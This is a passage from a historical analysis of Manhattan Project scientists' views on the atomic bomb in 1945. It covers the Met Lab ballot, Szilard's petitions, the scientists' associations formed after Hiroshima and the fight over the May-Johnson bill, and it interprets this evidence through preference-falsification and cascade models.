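These papers show that at least Bohr, Szilard and Franck's committee had detailed concerns months or years before Hiroshima. But they record the opinions of people who chose to write, through channels their employer allowed, to readers they hoped to persuade. A scientist writing to the Secretary of War had reason to stress American security and play down moral objections. In 1960 Szilard said he did not believe a demonstration had been the real issue, because threatening violence to end a war was in a sense as immoral as using violence. He said the United States should have negotiated. If he already thought so in 1945, the report he signed gave only part of his opinion.

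Fear of colleagues or superiors does not explain the public silence of these particular scientists very well, because they signed unwelcome opinions and gave them to the authorities. Bohr's treatment shows that even permitted dissent carried some risk, and a junior scientist who heard of it might have decided to keep his views to himself. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, and Groves replied that he had heard no rumors of it. Either the doubts had not reached him or he did not think they counted.

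The law explains more. Bohr turned down Einstein's plan because of it, and even the scientists who dodged the Army's rule about meetings did not take their case to a newspaper. Loyalty had the same effect, and the two are hard to separate. Franck's committee wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for building one, and even after Germany's defeat its members asked only to influence how the government used the weapon. The Panel felt an obligation to help save American lives. Lack of time was probably a bigger factor at Los Alamos than at Chicago, where work had slowed, although the laboratories also differed in other ways.

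The scientists who wrote memoranda had already formed their views and mainly lacked permission to publish them, so the evidence fits a lifted ban better than a threshold cascade. The evidence is much weaker for the thousands who left no memorandum. Some may have agreed with Franck and assumed they were nearly alone, and others may have agreed with the Panel or given the matter no thought. Before the Met Lab held a ballot in July, the closest thing to a count of scientists' views was the Panel's remark that opinions were not unanimous.

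## The July 1945 ballot and petitions

In July 1945 some Manhattan Project scientists voted on how the government should use the bomb, and others signed petitions about it. Their votes and signatures are the closest thing to a measurement of scientists' private opinions before Hiroshima.

### The ballot at the Met Lab

Arthur Compton suggested the ballot in a letter, and Farrington Daniels, the chemist who ran the Met Lab under him, carried it out. Daniels (1945) described the procedure in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He took excerpts from Compton's letter, marked "Secret," to eight section chiefs in person. Each chief showed the questions individually to some members of the group, and each voter put the number of the option closest to their view into an envelope. The chiefs then returned every copy for destruction. Daniels left the Patent Division and the Argonne Laboratory,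 the project's reactor site outside Chicago, out of the poll. He estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in making Japan surrender quickly, at the least cost in American soldiers' lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan," then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
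| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The published transcription of the memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but July 18, 1945 was a Wednesday. July 12 was a Thursday, and Ptak (2008) places the vote before the first bomb test on July 16. July 12 is therefore almost certainly the correct date, which means the voters were choosing how to use an untested weapon.

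### One result, several headlines

No option won a majority, so anyone who wanted to report one had to add options together.

| Options added | Votes | Share | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 131 | 87% | Scientists accept military use, at least eventually |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 124 | 83% | Scientists want some kind of demonstration first |
| 2 and 3 | 108 | 72% | Scientists want a demonstration and a new offer before full use |
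| 1 and 2 | 92 | 61% | Scientists want military action in Japan from the start |
| 4 and 5 | 19 | 13% | Few scientists oppose all military use |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, cited the votes for the first two options in July 1945 as evidence that scientists supported the Army's plans, and he gave the 61% figure in his memoirs. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, calls this inaccurate and prefers 72%. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* says the figures were manipulated to produce 87%. The arithmetic behind 87% is correct, because the first three options all allowed full use if Japan refused to surrender. But the figure is misleading because it leaves out that 108 of those 131 people wanted a demonstration first.

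When officials in Washington asked Compton on July 23 for his own opinion, he replied that his vote was with the majority. He thought the bomb should be used, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender," Ptak reports.

The biggest difficulty is knowing what the 69 people who chose option 2 thought a "military demonstration in Japan" was. According to Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, the phrase could suggest a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but people also often used it as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike. Option 2 also promised a new chance to surrender "before full use", which makes the limited reading more natural. But an official could have argued that Hiroshima was the demonstration and the days before Nagasaki were the new chance. The share of voters who clearly wanted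 a harmless demonstration is 37% (the 55 people who chose options 3 and 4) if option 2 meant an attack of any kind, and 83% if it meant something harmless.

The people who did not vote matter less. If the 150 voters were two-thirds of those eligible, another 75 did not take part. Even if all 75 had favored option 1, 55% of the whole group would still have wanted some kind of demonstration first. Ptak says there were about 250 scientists to poll, which would lower that worst case to almost exactly half. The influence of the section chiefs, who chose which of their people saw the questions, is harder to allow for.

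Daniels also did not ask about the Soviet Union, an arms race or international control. A scientist could choose option 1 and still be very concerned about all three. The Scientific Panel, for example, had recommended both military use and telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it.

### Szilard's two drafts

Szilard had been collecting signatures for a petition at the Met Lab since the beginning of the month. According to Atomic Archive, Groves had the scientists polled because he had heard about the petition. Daniels mentioned only Compton's letter, but Groves may have prompted it.

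In the first draft of his petition, dated July 3, Szilard called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He wrote that American air forces were already bombing Japanese cities with methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed this draft, although Szilard later remembered about 53.

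Szilard then rewrote the petition to attract more signers. In the final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he dropped the language about ruthlessness and the comparison with Germany. He added a warning that if rival powers acquired the bomb without any control, American cities would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he wanted the President to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

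Compton told Nichols that Szilard had tried and failed to get signatures for a ban on using the bomb in the war. Kirstein argues that Compton was wrong, because both drafts allowed the bomb's use if Japan rejected published terms. Kirstein is right about the body of the first draft, but its closing request made no such exception and asked Truman to rule that the United States "shall not, in the present phase of the war," use atomic bombs. A busy chemist deciding whether to sign would probably have focused on that sentence. Kirstein therefore underrates the change between the drafts, although Compton exaggerated when he treated a draft with more than 50 signatures as a failure.

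The softer version ended up with 70 names, a net gain of 11 if the first count was 59. In those two weeks, the bomb had also been tested successfully, and people had had time to find out which of their colleagues had signed the first draft. The rise could be partly a small threshold cascade, but the totals are not enough to distinguish that from the effect of the milder language.

The signers still disagreed about tactics. In a covering letter to Compton on July 19, Szilard explained that some wanted the government to reveal the bomb early so that other nations would not become suspicious. Others wanted the government to wait until it had decided on a postwar arms control policy.

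### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Szilard also sent the first draft to colleagues at other sites. In his cover letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he doubted that the petition would change anything, but he wanted many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record." Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, he wrote, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by doing so. He thought the project's scientists risked only "the displeasure" of some of the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, looking for evidence that Szilard had breached security.

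Eugene Wigner, a physicist at the Met Lab, took a copy of Szilard's petition to Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge. On July 13, eighteen scientists there signed a statement that agreed with the petition in essence but replaced its last paragraph, which had made its request without conditions. They would accept the use of the bomb if Japan had been able to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, if it had received a convincing warning of a new weapon, and if America's allies shared the responsibility. This is good evidence that the wording of the original paragraph put people off.

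A larger group at Clinton signed another text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb to Japan before using it without restriction. One signer was Howard Gest, a young chemist in the laboratory who later became a microbiologist. In 1989 he heard that the National Archives was about to exhibit the petition as the work of 70 signers. He knew that this left out his colleagues, so he went to the files and counted 67 signatures from Oak Ridge. The journalist Peter Wyden had written that 88 people signed there and that more were ready to sign when the military stopped the circulation. Wyden also wrote that a colonel "bawled out" Wigner for hinting that the bomb was nearly ready.

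Oak Ridge also had opponents of Szilard's petition. George Parker and D. S. Ballantine wrote a counter-petition accusing Szilard of endangering the project's security. They thought people would come to see the bomb as just another weapon, and they claimed to speak for parents with children in the foxholes and warships of the Pacific. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker hoped the bomb would help American diplomacy "tame" the Russians. But in September Ballantine, who had wanted the bomb used, signed a petition criticizing Groves for telling the public that an American monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war.

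| Text | Site | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's first draft, July 3 | Met Lab | 59, or about 53 by Szilard's later recollection |
| Amended version, July 13 | Oak Ridge | 18 |
| Szilard's final version, July 17 | Met Lab | 70 in the archives; Szilard reported 67 |
| Petition for a demonstration | Oak Ridge | 67 by Gest's count |
| Counter-petition | Oak Ridge | 2 |

Other sources give different numbers. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, counts Szilard and 68 other signers at Chicago. The Chicago names were spread over nine sheets, with two to fourteen on each, so they were easy to miscount. Some of the larger figures seem to be totals for several petitions. Kirstein is astonished that two historians put 155 names on the July 17 petition, but 155 is the total for the two Oak Ridge petitions and the final Chicago one. His own figure of 87 for Oak Ridge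 is the sum of the 67, the 18 and the two opponents.

Nobody at Los Alamos signed Szilard's petition. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist there, to pass it around, but Teller took it to Oppenheimer first. Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer thwarted its distribution because he thought scientists should not try to influence such decisions, and Wyden writes that he ruled against it. Gest concludes that he merely talked Teller out of circulating it. Teller later said he was sorry he had listened, though the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that the two men had agreed all along. In any case, most of the laboratory never had the chance to sign, so the lack of signatures gives almost no information about what its scientists thought.

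### A slow route to a secret file

Szilard reluctantly gave the petition to Compton on July 19 because colleagues wanted it to go through official channels. He put the signed copy in a sealed envelope and asked that only someone authorized to open the President's mail see the names. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on July 25, commenting that, taken together, they generally supported the plans for using the bomb. Nichols recommended forwarding them to the President, which he thought would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels.

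Groves held the package until August 1, when it reached Stimson's office. Officials there decided that sending it to the White House would serve "no useful purpose." According to a memorandum by R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, the proper authorities had already settled the matter, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was abroad. Truman never saw the petition. When Gest examined Szilard's envelope in the archives, he found that someone had torn it open roughly and that it held a single sheet with 12 names.

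The Army drew up lists of the Chicago signers, marked each one "Important" or "Not Important", and recorded when many of them had left the project. In a note to Szilard's petition, the researcher Gene Dannen concludes that the purpose was retaliation. Kirstein sees intrusive surveillance but no evidence of a purge. Scientists deciding whether to sign in July could not have known about the lists, but they might well have guessed that someone would keep a record of who signed.

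On August 11 Szilard told the Army that he would soon feel free to publish the petition, and a week later he offered it to the journal *Science*. Groves had it reclassified as secret. In a letter stamped "Secret," an officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Compton and Daniels published the ballot results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. The Atomic Energy Commission declassified Szilard's own copy of the petition in July 1957, and the Army's papers followed in 1958.

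### Votes, signatures and thresholds

The secret ballot comes close to measuring what Kuran meant by a private preference. A voter could put a number in an envelope without waiting for others to act, so the counts don't show thresholds. They do show that most of those polled wanted more restraint than option 1 before anyone had seen the damage at Hiroshima, which is hard to explain by a common shock alone. But the opinion was moderate, and only 19 people rejected all military use.

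Signing carried some risk, and people could see the names already on their sheet, so thresholds could have affected who signed. A historian would need to know the order in which people signed to estimate those thresholds, and Granovetter's warning about such estimates would still apply. Nine sheets went around different parts of the laboratory, so there was no single sequence of signatures.

In the ballot, 127 people chose something other than option 1, while only 70 signed the petition. The difference of 57 does not measure how many people hid their views when they had to give their names, because the two groups and the questions differed. The signers included technical staff and a physicist from Argonne, which Daniels had not polled. Szilard's petition called for published surrender terms and did not mention a demonstration. Five of the seven members of Franck's committee, including Franck,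 did not sign the final petition. Timidity is very unlikely to be the reason, since they had signed a bolder document for the Secretary of War only five weeks earlier.

Nobody asked the scientists how many of their colleagues they thought agreed with them, as a test for pluralistic ignorance would require. They could have learned the actual number from the ballot results, but Daniels sent those up to Compton, and nothing in his memo suggests that the voters saw them. Gest found no evidence that Szilard, who organized the petition, ever knew how many people at Oak Ridge had signed. If he did not, he underestimated his support by about half.

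Neither the ballot nor the petitions required anyone to speak in public. A scientist could vote or sign without breaking the secrecy laws, and Szilard had tried to keep the signers' names even from the Army. His conduct in August is better evidence of what kept scientists from speaking publicly. He was as ready to speak as anyone in the project, and by then he knew that dozens of colleagues at Chicago supported him. Yet on August 25, with the war over, he telegraphed *Science* that he was unable to release the text of his petition. The Army had classified it, and more signatures would not have changed that.

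## How the scientists organized after Hiroshima

On August 6, 1945, the White House announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Within three months, scientists at four Manhattan Project sites had formed associations, and their delegates had founded a national federation. The dates help show whether concern spread from one group to another or each group acted independently.

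### What the government made public

After Hiroshima, the press could write about the bomb project, and scientists could admit that they had worked on it. Published accounts also showed reporters whom to ask. Time's *Atomic Age: Manhattan District* put the project's workforce at 125,000 and named Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi as leaders of the Chicago laboratory. On August 12 the government released the Smyth Report, which Groves had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to prepare in advance. It covered the sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Smyth also named Oppenheimer as the director of Los Alamos and listed universities from which the laboratory's staff had come.

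The published Smyth Report also showed scientists what they could and could not discuss. It dealt almost entirely with the work of physicists. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it "brilliantly misleading" because it largely left out the harder problems, which were in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. Some critics still accused Smyth of endangering national security.

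In a September 15 letter that survives among Szilard's papers (1945), Groves spelled out the rule to Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago. Scientists could discuss only what was in the Smyth Report and other authorized releases. The supply of raw materials, the current state of research, the design of the bomb, the stockpile and the rate of production all remained secret. The scientists could therefore make only part of their main argument. They could explain that the physics of fission was not an American secret, but they could not safely repeat what Franck's committee had written in June about uranium supplies and the growth of production.

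### The request for restraint

After Japan surrendered, Nichols wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting had not changed the limits on disclosure and that the Espionage Act still applied. He added that the Army must control "loose talk and speculation," which went further than protecting secrets because people can speculate without knowing any.

Groves went just as far in his letter to Hutchins, who was planning a conference on the new weapons for scientists, public officials and other citizens from September 19 to 22. Groves thought it impossible to keep people with different levels of clearance within the proper limits. He pointed out that the university still had a secret contract with the War Department, and wrote that even wild speculation would do harm at a university that had helped develop the bomb. He did not forbid the conference, but he asked Hutchins to draw the participants'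 attention to a new presidential announcement and offered the advice of an officer already in Chicago.

The War Department also made a more general request of the scientists, asking for "the greatest possible reserve," as Szilard recalled in a December 1945 article quoted in Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004). Drueding traces the request to Groves and thinks laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. In October, Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, complained that the members of the Scientific Panel had told their colleagues to have faith in them and not to influence atomic energy legislation.

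The new associations largely complied. According to Drueding, they stayed publicly quiet for two months, until the War Department's May-Johnson bill reached Congress on October 3. Some individuals were less patient. Szilard had already tried to publish his petition, and in September Franck enlisted 65 members of the Chicago faculty to urge Truman to share nuclear secrets to avoid an arms race, according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. Franck's proposal was bold, but he addressed it to the President, much as he had taken his June report to the Secretary of War.

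Scientists could lawfully have said a good deal in the more than seven weeks between the Smyth Report and the bill, but most stayed quiet. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the lifted-ban explanation, in which everyone speaks on the day of release. Shock alone does not easily explain the quiet either, because Hiroshima was freshest in people's minds in August. The government had replaced part of a legal ban with a request, and most scientists honored it while they organized.

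### The site associations

The Los Alamos scientists organized first. They founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists (ALAS) on August 30, according to SNAC's *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*, an entry in an online directory of archival records. The only available figure for the founding, about 500 people, comes from *The Atomic Genie* (2011) on the trivia site Futility Closet, which also reports that members stressed the first syllable of ALAS.

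The founders declared that their special knowledge gave them, in certain spheres, political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. In June, the four physicists of the Scientific Panel, including the founders' own director, had disclaimed any special competence in such matters. The founders also wanted a forum through which members could express their views "publicly and authoritatively," even though the request for restraint was still in force.

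The Met Lab's scientists founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on September 26 and adopted a constitution on October 30. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*, membership was open to past and present scientific employees of the whole Manhattan Project who had worked on some aspect of the bomb. The organization aimed to work out what scientists thought and what their responsibilities were, and to educate the public. Its members included Franck, Szilard, and Farrington Daniels, who had run the July ballot. John Simpson was also a member. By his own account, he had not known during the war that Franck and Szilard shared his worries.

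About 200 of the Met Lab's scientists, or roughly 90%, joined, according to the catalog of the *University of Chicago collection of atomic scientists' printed and near-print material*. That implies a total of about 222, which is plausible because about 225 people were eligible for Daniels's ballot. Almost three times as many scientists joined as the 70 who had signed Szilard's final petition in July. This doesn't mean that the number of worried scientists had tripled, because the petition asked the President to hold back a weapon in wartime, while those who joined only had to agree that scientists should discuss the subject and inform the public.

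The record for Oak Ridge is more confusing because scientists and engineers there formed several groups. The staff of Clinton Laboratories had one, and the engineers and the scientists of the production plants had others. According to the UC San Diego Library, they did not all merge until June 1946. Howard Gest, who had signed one of the Oak Ridge petitions, recalled in a memoir hosted by Indiana University that the Clinton group began in 1944 or early 1945. If so, its founding was not a response to the bombings. Drueding places the founding of the associations after the bombings, though she says that scientists at Clinton had been worrying about the atomic age for three years. Gest may have been remembering an informal discussion group that later took the name, and a date recalled decades afterward is weak evidence.

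New York is the most poorly documented of the four. A surviving preliminary statement by a group calling itself the Association of Manhattan District Scientists may come from there. An online essay, *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists*, dates the statement to August 1945 but also describes it as a response to the May-Johnson bill, so it was more likely written in October or later. The group argued that continued secrecy would damage research and give other countries a reason to hide their own atomic work. Each country would then fear what the others were building, and an aggressive one would be tempted to strike first. Franck's committee had predicted the same arms race in June, but this group put more of the blame on secrecy.

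| Date | Event | Days after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 1945 | The government releases the Smyth Report | 6 |
| August 30 | Scientists at Los Alamos found their association | 24 |
| September 26 | Scientists at the Met Lab found theirs | 51 |
| October 3 | The May-Johnson bill reaches Congress | 58 |
| October 15 | Several scientists are working from a Washington hotel | 70 |
| October 31 | Harvard and MIT scientists release a joint statement | 86 |
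| November 1 | Delegates from four sites form the Federation of Atomic Scientists | 87 |
| January 5, 1946 | The widened Federation of American Scientists replaces it | 152 |

Officials had already stopped Szilard's petition by classifying it, but it is less clear who stopped the eleventh issue of the Los Alamos association's weekly newsletter. The newsletter had started on October 25, according to the catalog entry for the Association of Los Alamos Scientists' *The Los Alamos News Letter, October 25, 1945*. The American Institute of Physics' *Los Alamos newsletter, January 1946* describes a surviving copy of the eleventh issue, with a note that it was never distributed and that the other copies were destroyed, but no reason why. The issue included an article on the constitution of the Federation of American Scientists. If the newsletter came out every week, this issue was due on January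 3, two days before the federation was founded, so the editors may have held the issue back because it was premature.

### How independent the associations were

J. H. Rush, the Federation's secretary-treasurer, wrote in The Key Reporter (1947), the news magazine of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, that the groups at Los Alamos, Chicago, Oak Ridge and New York formed spontaneously and "with little contact at first." By his account, they took in about 90% of the research scientists at those laboratories. He also thought that nearly all the project's scientists had seen, more or less clearly, that trouble lay ahead.

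If Rush was right about contact between the sites, the associations did not begin because one site influenced another. Something must have affected all four sites at about the same time, and the obvious candidates are the bombings and the release of information that came with them. These happened within a week of each other, so their effects cannot be distinguished by timing.

Rush had a reason to emphasize spontaneity, since he was an officer of the Federation and was answering people who still dismissed the associations as "juvenile uprisings." The Federation's later account, *The Legacy of the Federation of American Scientists*, also describes local groups that had "sprung up spontaneously," but the organization may be repeating its own tradition.

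The sites were also not completely isolated during the war. By Gest's account, scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge could telephone Los Alamos until the authorities suddenly prohibited the calls, which led Szilard to realize that a test was near. Wigner carried Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge in July. In June, two groups with no signer in common had written to the authorities within five days of each other, asking them to appoint Harold Urey to the Scientific Panel. One group included Lothar Nordheim and Alvin Weinberg, and the other was at the Met Lab. Their letters survive in the same file as Nichols's. The groups may have coordinated, or they may have noticed separately that nobody on the panel represented chemistry.

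The Met Lab's scientists in Chicago founded their association 27 days after the Los Alamos meeting, so news of that meeting could have encouraged them. But if concern had simply spread outward from the most worried laboratory, Chicago should have gone first. Szilard's organizing cannot have been essential either, because the first association formed at Los Alamos, where his petition never circulated. The founding dates are an imperfect guide, though, because Chicago's scientists had been meeting since 1944 and may have felt less need for a formal body, so the order shows only that the Los Alamos scientists did not need Chicago's example.

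The 90% figure does little to distinguish a common shock from a complete cascade, because nearly everyone would end up joining in either case. At a meeting of several hundred colleagues, each hesitant physicist would learn at once that he was not alone. A cascade could therefore finish in one evening, and the historical record would show only a single date. The evidence supports a common cause across the sites but leaves open how much the scientists at each site influenced one another.

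The dates count against the idea that scientists organized mainly to defend their professional interests. The Los Alamos association was 34 days old when the May-Johnson bill reached Congress, and the Chicago one was a week old. Rush recalled that the scientists already had tentative plans for a nationwide educational effort and that the bill diverted them from it. Professional interests could still have been one motive, because scientists had resented wartime controls for years and some may have heard that a bill was coming. But the bill explains the timing of their lobbying much better than it explains the founding of their associations.

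*Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a University of Washington thesis, argues instead that the scientists had been too weakly organized to be heard. Before the war, science had few formal channels to the federal government, and the Met Lab's complaints got lost in committees and internal memoranda. After the bombings, the scientists combined into national organizations and became a respectable lobby. This explains well why officials listened in the autumn but not in June. However, it overstates the lack of a channel, because the Scientific Panel did answer the Franck report. It also does not explain why scientists built organizations in August 1945 and not earlier. The bombings and the lifting of secrecy are still needed to explain that timing.

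### From four sites to a federation

After October 3 the associations were clearly in contact. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago around October 9, and the Chicago association met that evening. Anderson was visiting from Los Alamos. According to Drueding, he wrote to William Higinbotham, the chairman of the Los Alamos association, that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi was shaken. By October 15 several scientists were working from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. The associations pooled their money, and members who could get leave took turns coming, two or three at a time from each site.

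Rush's Key Reporter article dates the Federation to November 1, when eight scientists from the four sites met in a Washington hotel room. Drueding says scientists had gathered to found it by October 31. Rush is the better authority on the date because he held office in the Federation and wrote within two years of the event. The founders set up a governing council of whichever delegates were in Washington at the time. This was practical for people with jobs elsewhere, and it meant the Federation's leadership kept changing.

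Only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older. But Rush insisted that the associations' charter members also included section chiefs and directors of divisions and laboratories, and Daniels's membership at Chicago supports this. The government's top scientific advisers did not join the associations, though Oppenheimer stayed on friendly terms with them. On November 2, shortly after he resigned as director, he spoke to the Los Alamos association as "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in," according to the text published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (Oppenheimer, 2023).

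Anderson's letter is good evidence of influence between sites, since it brought Chicago's alarm to Los Alamos within days. But the bill was also a new shock to every laboratory at once, so the scientists might have mobilized without the letter. The associations probably did make it easier to speak out. By October a scientist at Chicago could see that most of his colleagues belonged, and his colleagues could see it too. A delegate who went to Washington had hundreds of people behind him and did not have to be the first to speak. Anyone who would speak only once a certain share of colleagues had joined would have found that share already reached. This would make the public campaign partly the result of a cascade even if the associations themselves were not, though no surviving document shows how many delegates would have gone alone.

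### Scientists from outside the bomb project

On October 31, a group of 515 scientists at Harvard and MIT released a statement that called for international control and warned of an arms race. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945) described them as having done war research on the atomic bomb. That is doubtful for many of them, because MIT's largest wartime laboratory had worked on radar. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946*, staff from the two universities also made up most of the Association of Cambridge Scientists, which formed in late 1945 in response to the growing controversy over atomic energy.

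Rush recalled that scientists from radar, rocket and biological warfare projects, and people in ordinary university laboratories, were organizing at the same time. On January 5, 1946, the atomic scientists joined these groups to form the Federation of American Scientists, which began as a federation of seven associations, according to SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016). The Washington Association of Scientists formed the same month to impress the possibilities of atomic energy on the public, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the Washington Association of Scientists Records 1946-1957* (2007).

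The Federation's peak membership is usually put at about 3,000. *Our History*, by the Federation of American Scientists, gives nearly 2,500 members by 1948. Even 3,000 was a small share of American scientists. The Federation was strong because it had recruited nearly all of the few hundred people at each laboratory who could speak about the bomb from experience.

The later joiners fit a model of influence better than the first associations do. Radar physicists in Cambridge learned about Hiroshima on the same day as chemists in Chicago and had less reason to fear giving away atomic secrets, so they could have organized in August if the bombing alone had been enough to make them do so. Many organized only after the atomic scientists had set an example and the bill had started a public fight. The Cambridge group was also in close touch with the other associations, whose newsletters, press releases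 and statements make up most of its surviving records.

But fear of being alone probably had little to do with their delay, so this may have been closer to an information cascade than to the kind Kuran described. Scientists outside the project could check the basic physics in the Smyth Report, but they had to rely largely on the project's scientists to judge how soon another country could build a bomb. When 515 of them warned of an arms race, they made the warning more prominent and respectable but added much less independent evidence that it was right.

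## The fight in Congress over civilian control

The bill that drew the new associations into politics came from the War Department. Army general Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a lawyer in private practice, drafted it with the Interim Committee, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They started from plans by Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency and changed them in important ways, according to EBSCO. On October 3, 1945, Truman sent Congress a message asking for a law on atomic energy. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill the same day.

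### What the May-Johnson bill provided

The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator. The President would appoint these officials with the Senate's consent and could remove them at any time in the national interest. The commission would take custody of ores, plants, stocks of material, patents, contracts, and technical information and its sources. It would also have full power over research on any scale involving fission or the transmutation of elements, including small university experiments, though the bill directed it to encourage research in universities and hospitals.

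The commission could keep secret any information it wished. Anyone who broke its security rules could face a fine of $100,000 and ten years in prison, and anyone who passed on information with intent to endanger the United States could face $300,000 and thirty years. (The museum gives five years as the lower prison term, but Drueding and Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* both give ten.)

The bill did not hand atomic energy to the Army, though people often remember it as a plan for military control. Drueding points out that it neither required nor barred military officers as administrators, and she does not consider it an overt grab for power. The scientists' charge of military control rested on guesses about how the commission would work in practice. In a letter to William Higinbotham at Los Alamos, Herbert Anderson wrote that people at the Met Lab expected an Army man as administrator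 and a Navy man as deputy. They also expected the part-time commissioners, who would have other jobs, to leave most decisions to those two. These guesses were reasonable, since the Army had run the project for three years and the War Department had written the bill. But there was also an innocent explanation for the part-time commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves thought the government could get more eminent commissioners if they did not have to work full-time.

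Drueding thinks the bill's omissions worried the scientists most. It made no allowance for a future international agreement and contained little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist in the Oak Ridge association, said that a scientist in another country would read it and think, "Those fellows over in the States are getting ready to bomb us." Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the machinery of control while some people thought its purpose was to build power plants and others wanted bombs to "blast the hell out of Russia."

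The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations also objected that the commission could use its security rules to hide its own decisions from critics. They claimed that it answered to nobody, including the President, which was an exaggeration if Drueding is right that the President could remove its officials. Szilard and Anderson told May's committee that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. Of the scientists' arguments, this one comes closest to professional self-interest, though someone who wanted a strong American atomic program could have made it too.

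### Two weeks in October

May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9. Groves, Bush, Conant and Secretary of War Robert Patterson all spoke for the bill. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, also spoke for it, arguing that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it."

Szilard's copies of the bill reached Chicago at about the same time. In his letter to Higinbotham, Anderson said his confidence in the Scientific Panel was shaken, but he also excused its members. He believed that someone had duped them and that they had never had a chance to see the bill. According to a popular rumor, Groves had only described it to them aloud and had left out the possibility of military control. Drueding finds no proof of this, but she thinks the panel's behavior over the following weeks is consistent with it.

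On October 11, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, but not Compton, replied to the dissent from Chicago with a telegram for public release. They said the country needed a law at once so that work in the field could continue, and they called the bill "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration." They hoped to quiet the debate until the panel could meet the following week. Many of the scientists were drafting their own responses and took the telegram as an affront.

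Oppenheimer soon sounded less certain. He told a congressional committee that he didn't know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill." He said a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom, but he did not know whether it would. He also denied any direct role in writing the bill, which alarmed scientists who had assumed the panel was representing them while the War Department drafted it.

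Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." By then delegates from the laboratories were visiting members of Congress, and Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California was saying that the public must know more before its representatives acted. May gave in and held a second day of hearings on October 18. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton said he had not joined the telegram because he disliked the security provisions and thought the bill paid too little attention to the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed quickly, with an amendment to keep the commission from holding up scientific work. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session* (1945), is only 141 pages long.

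The following week the committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the security rules. TIME's *The Guilty Men* described the committee as "flooded with scientists' protests." Drueding writes that letters against the bill poured in from all over the country, but she gives no total, and the protests she does count were small. Sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders sent a telegram on October 23, and fifty scientists in San Diego wrote to their congressmen on November 5. The largest collective letter she describes, with about 200 signers in the Los Angeles area, supported the bill. Oppenheimer signed it, as did some people from the Huntington Library, so not all the signers were scientists. The opposition's strength was in the associations, which could speak for most of the scientists at their laboratories. The small petitions do not show how many scientists outside the project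 agreed with the associations.

During this fortnight in October the alarm passed from person to person, which fits a cascade better than August, when the first associations formed with little contact between sites. Szilard carried the text to Chicago, the scientists there met that night, and Anderson sent their interpretation to Los Alamos. Truman's message had been public since October 3, yet Drueding describes no organized protest at Chicago until the copies arrived about six days later.

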